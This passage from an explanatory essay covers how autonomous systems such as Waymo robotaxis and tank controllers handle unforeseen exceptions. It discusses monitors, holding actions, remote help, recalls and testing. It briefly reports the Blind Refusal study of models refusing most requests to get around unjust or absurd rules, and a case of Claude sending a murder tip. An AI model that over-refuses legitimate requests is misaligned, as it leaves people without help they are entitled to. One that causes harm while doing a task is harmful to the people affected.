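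Stopping to ask takes time and can do harm. In one of DiSorbo's scenarios, a driver at a red light sees someone faint on the pavement ahead, with no other cars around, and 83.3% of people would drive through the light to help. A car that waited for permission would in effect be following the strict rule. A rule to ask when in doubt also doesn't help when the agent fails to notice a problem. Anthropic thought Claude was only producing example content when it sent the murder tip, so this rule might not have stopped it.

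A more basic objection is that some rules don't deserve obedience. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, gave models 14,650 requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of them. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed, but they usually still did not help. Pattison and Manuali consider this a failure of moral reasoning. Yet a model that explains its objection to a rule and still declines to break it is doing much what the compromise recommends.

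Whether the refusal is a failure depends partly on what the model can check. Pattison and Manuali designed their cases so that the rules were indefensible, but in ordinary use a model is often given only one side of the story, and someone who wants to break a fair rule can describe it as unfair. That is a good reason for caution when a mistake would harm somebody who relies on the rule, like the crew in the pipe, but not for refusing flour that costs a cent too much.

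## What should a designer of an autonomous system do about exceptions?

Designers can't list every exception, but they can decide in advance what a machine will do while nobody knows what is wrong. A design that combines the methods that have worked best has six parts: a fast routine, an independent monitor, a holding action, deliberation, a request for human help, and a test of new rules before they are added to the routine.

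1. The controller opens valve A when the reading reaches 80. This is quick and nearly always right.
2. A monitor compares the readings with the fall that an open valve should produce. It has its own gauge, since a monitor that relied on the controller's gauge would repeat the controller's errors.
3. If the readings don't fit, the monitor shuts off the gas supply. This holding action stops the rise whether the cause is debris, a doubled inflow or something nobody has thought of.
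4. A slower program reasons from the facts that debris has probably blocked A's outlet and that opening B would drain the tank.
5. If the program cannot tell two explanations apart, or if its remedy would break a binding rule such as the lock on B, it asks an operator.
6. Afterwards somebody drafts a rule to open B when the gas keeps rising with A open. The rule joins the routine only after it has worked on recorded and simulated cases, including ordinary ones in which it should do nothing. PreAct's results show the need for such a test.

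The system takes the holding action before it diagnoses the problem, to gain time, as the crew of Qantas flight 32 did by circling. But a plant produces nothing while its gas supply is off, so the designer wants the monitor to wait as long as it safely can before acting.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers have worked out how long that is for one family of designs, known as *run-time assurance*. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs well, although nobody can fully verify it. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a small decision program chooses between the two. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller has a backup based on the older, well-tried control laws of the 747.

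The complex controller may stay in charge only while the simple one could still rescue the system. For the tank, let *x* be the current reading, *L* the limit, *r* the fastest possible rise, *T* the time until the next check and *d* the time the backup needs to take effect. The complex controller keeps control as long as

*x* + *r*(*T* + *d*) < *L*.

Suppose the limit is 100, the gas can rise by at most 5 units a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the supply takes a minute to close. The backup must then take over at 90. On the day of the debris, the controller opens A at 80, the reading climbs to 85 and then 90, and the backup closes the supply. The gas peaks at 95. The condition for switching depends only on the gas reading and not on what caused it, so it works equally well for causes that nobody has listed. Even if the complex controller were a neural policy, the engineers would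 not have to verify the network.

A more cautious condition can make the routine useless. If the engineer also wants protection against a doubled inflow, *r* becomes 10 and the backup takes over at 80, the same reading at which the routine opens A, so the plant would shut down every time the pressure was high. Checking every six seconds instead of every minute would raise the threshold to 89, which would let the routine open A before the backup takes over.

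The guarantee depends on a correct value of *r*, an accurate gauge and a supply valve that closes. These assumptions are few enough to test regularly. F-16 fighters carry a comparable system, which keeps calculating whether an automatic roll and climb would still clear the ground, and takes over when there is almost no room left. Such assumptions are harder to state for a car than for a tank or an aircraft, because other drivers move, unlike hills, and a car has no single action that is safe everywhere.

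### How Waymo's cars get help

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. They give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In a 2024 post about what it calls fleet response, Waymo explains that a car in an ambiguous scene can send a question to a remote worker, who sees what its cameras see. The worker can tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car's software takes the answer into account and continues driving. Because the worker mostly supplies missing facts and does not steer, a slow connection delays the car but does not make it swerve.

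Remote workers also help after accidents. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, objects to calling such driving autonomous because so many people support it.

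Remote help mostly depends on the car sending a request, which it will not do if it has misclassified a closed lane as open.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

This happened repeatedly in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, gives Waymo's account. In six events in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones that they had not recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says that in the May events the software may have failed to recognise the zone, or may have wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of the zone.

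Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and updated their software in June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave the zones higher priority and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote workers do more for a car that had entered one. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June according to the filing, but in late July according to Sataua.

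The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In early November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

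On 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways until the company shows that it has an effective fix. Workers and equipment were present in the zones the cars kept entering, according to a spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

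The problem's return shows that the June update was not enough, and that whatever tests it passed did not resemble the autumn closures closely enough. The update may still have helped, but the thirteen events in spring and eleven in autumn are hard to compare without knowing how many freeway miles the vehicles drove in each season.

Keeping cars away from situations they handle badly is sensible. Waymo did this after a flood in April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Such limits work immediately and require no reasoning by the car. But they can't protect against an exception the first time it appears, because somebody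 has to know which situation to avoid.

### What a good average shows

According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Reimer cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

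Even for an unchanged car, a crash rate averaged over all driving is a poor measure of safety in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. They would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs past a lane closure, and that the fleet is twenty times as dangerous as a human driver there. The fleet would have about two crashes in those 27,000 miles. If it handled closures perfectly, its overall reduction in crashes would rise only from 82.0% to 82.2%.

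The eleven autumn events caused no crashes, so a count of injuries would not include them. They are also weak evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane independently had a 24% chance of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of eleven entries without one. A collision in a construction zone may also involve a worker on foot.

The average still matters. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing its cars with human drivers would injure more people on ordinary streets, and a regulator who considered only the closures would make a bad decision. The average is a good reason to trust the routine in the conditions where Waymo measured it. Evaluating the switch out of the routine requires a count of exceptions and a record of how the cars handled each one.

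### When stopping is dangerous

A car's natural holding action is to stop, which usually works on a city street. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway may cause a crash behind it, and stopping on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station is no better. Marron and colleagues noted that, under their rule about slowing down in a confusing scene, a delivery robot in a factory can stop immediately, whereas a car on a highway should reduce its speed. Waymo's car at the flood followed something like this rule, but reducing speed was not enough.

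Pulling over is often a better holding action than stopping, but it can also cause serious harm. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then followed its usual procedure of moving out of traffic after a collision, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The procedure was a compiled rule, and a person under the car was a silent exception to it. In Santa Monica, by contrast, the Waymo car stayed where it was until someone directed it.

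A car needs several holding actions and a quick way to choose among them. The choice must depend on facts its sensors can check, such as whether the shoulder is clear or whether something may be under the car. If the car cannot establish those facts, the designer has to compare the worst harm each action could do. On a slow street, a stopped taxi delays traffic, which is clearly better than moving with a person trapped underneath. Where traffic moves at 65 mph, continuing slowly to the next exit may do less harm than stopping.

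Designers can also keep the car from reaching such a point. The software can check for closures before the car enters a freeway, when skipping the ramp adds a few minutes to the trip, and it can leave room to change lanes. Both precautions follow the Simplex condition that the car should not enter a situation its backup could not get it out of.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. According to Waymo's account, published three days later, its cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. The requests came faster than workers could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* gives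 a less specific explanation, that the cars could not operate without signals.

Each request was reasonable by itself, but the requests had a common cause and arrived together. Suppose ten workers can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day, three requests arrive every minute. In a power cut, 30 arrive every minute for ten minutes. At the end of those ten minutes, the workers have answered 100 of the 300 requests, and the last car will wait another 20 minutes. With twice as many workers, it would still wait five minutes, and the workers would have little to do on normal days.

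A better remedy is to answer a shared question once for all the cars. If a worker can confirm that a whole district has lost power, every car there can treat its dark signals as four-way stops without requesting confirmation. Waymo announced a similar change, giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less hesitation. A wrong answer would reach every car in the district, so it needs more checking than an answer to one car. The cars also need somewhere to wait that doesn't block a junction, in case no answer comes.

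### Principles for robots and patterns for language models

Marron and colleagues, including the computer scientist David Harel, offered a longer list of abilities that machines need for handling unexpected events. Some would help with closed lanes. A car that finds its own lane empty beside a long queue should treat the lane as possibly blocked and join the queue. Copying other drivers is useful because they may have information the car lacks, but a Waymo probably gains nothing by copying another Waymo, since both run the same software.

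The list also covers ways of finding out more. For example, a robot could nudge a large object blocking its path to learn whether it is an empty box. A machine should detect when it has returned to an earlier state or when an action hasn't had the intended result. It should have information about what its sensors and motors can do beyond their usual job, and keep alternative ways of completing a task ready. If a taxi can't finish a trip, it should arrange other transport for its passenger. Finally, since a machine may not detect that it needs help, a passer-by should be able to warn it and a control centre should be able to stop it.

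These suggestions are sound, but Marron and colleagues drew them from discussions with professionals and a student workshop, not from tests, and did not specify a mechanism. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) makes a much more exact proposal. It describes thirteen ways to connect a language model with a rule engine, a program that derives conclusions from explicit rules. The patterns cover documents, conversations and transactions, but not robots. In all thirteen, the engine treats the model's text as data and never runs it unchecked. The engine stores each answer with a date, and a rule accepts the answer only if there is evidence for it, such as a quotation that appears in the source document.

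One pattern, "Division by Competence", resembles the switch from routine to deliberation. Rules handle the cases they can settle, and a model or a person handles those that come out unknown or contradictory. The engine in the catalogue's examples can treat a missing fact as unknown. If McCarthy's Prolog program had done this, it would have answered "unknown" about a can whose bacteria nobody had listed, and could have requested the list. But like an impasse in Soar, the pattern misses silent exceptions.

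"Fail-Safe Union" handles some exceptions by checking every case against several sources and applying the strictest result. A source that gives no answer counts in favor of caution. If a car's map shows an open lane, a vision model reports cones and the road authority's data feed is down, the car treats the lane as closed. A language model used as one of the sources can make the outcome more cautious but never less. This approach produces more false alarms. If each of three sources wrongly flags 2% of normal cases, independently of the others, about 5.9% of normal cases will be flagged. The approach also requires a fixed ranking of actions from lenient to strict, which a car does not always have, because stopping is cautious beside a school bus but may be reckless on a freeway.

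A designer can use Marron and colleagues' proposal to work out what a machine in a street or factory should be able to do, and Handschuh and colleagues' to specify who may decide what and how to record those decisions. Handschuh and colleagues insist, for example, that a failed call to the model, a garbled reply, an unclear judgement and a logical "unknown" are four different results. A remote assistance service needs the same distinction because it should respond differently when a worker could not tell and when no worker answered. They also report cases in which a model alone did as well as a model combined with rules, or better, so a designer should not assume that adding rules helps.

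The catalogue also includes a procedure for adding new rules to the routine. A model drafts a rule, and the program runs stored cases with and without it, then lists the cases that newly pass or fail. A person decides whether to adopt the rule. This procedure can catch a rule that fixes one problem but causes another, but only if the stored cases include one that the rule breaks.

### Testing the switch

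A repair can also fail to fix the original problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then driven on before the bus withdrew its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether the update meant to fix this failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

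Waymo's recalls involve failures at different stages, which a single pass rate would not show. The last row of the table covers a second recall in November, for which Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

| Exception | Did the car notice? | What did it do? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | No | Drove on | It missed the closure |
| Flooded road | Yes | Slowed down | It should have stopped |
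| Lane closures in the Bay Area | Unclear | Drove between the cones | It missed the closure or ranked another hazard above it |
| School bus | Yes | Stopped | It moved off too soon |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes | Followed the directions | It did not stay stopped once something hid the officer |

A test of how a machine handles exceptions should produce at least three scores. The first is the share of exceptions it notices, along with its rate of false alarms. The second is how often it chooses an acceptable response to the exceptions it notices, and the third is how often that response ends in a safe state or a finished task. Suppose one car notices 60% of road closures, responds acceptably to 90% of those, and recovers in 90% of the cases where it responds acceptably. Another notices 90%, responds acceptably to 60% of those, and recovers at the same rate. Both succeed about 49% of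 the time, but the first needs better detection and the second needs better judgement. Fault-injection studies of language agents have begun to separate these stages.

The last two rows of the table suggest also scoring whether a system returns to routine at the right time. Both cars stopped correctly but resumed driving while the reason for stopping was still there. A tester can test for this by hiding the officer behind a passing lorry for a few seconds, or by keeping the bus's lights on longer than usual.

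Each staged exception should be paired with an ordinary scene that differs only in the detail that matters. If cones close the lane in one run, they should be stacked on the shoulder in the other. Otherwise, a car that brakes for every cone would get a perfect score for noticing exceptions. The exception should come after a long stretch of normal driving. People outside the design team should choose it and keep it secret, because engineers who know the test will write a rule for it.

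In such tests, a tester needs 299 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than 1% of closures of a certain kind. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the simulated closures must vary as real ones do, with fallen signs, missing cones and workers who wave cars through. Some trials should put hundreds of cars into the same power cut, and in some the remote worker should answer late, wrongly or not at all. Since Waymo can replace its whole fleet's software within two weeks, as it did in June, the tester will have to repeat the trials for every update that could affect the switch.
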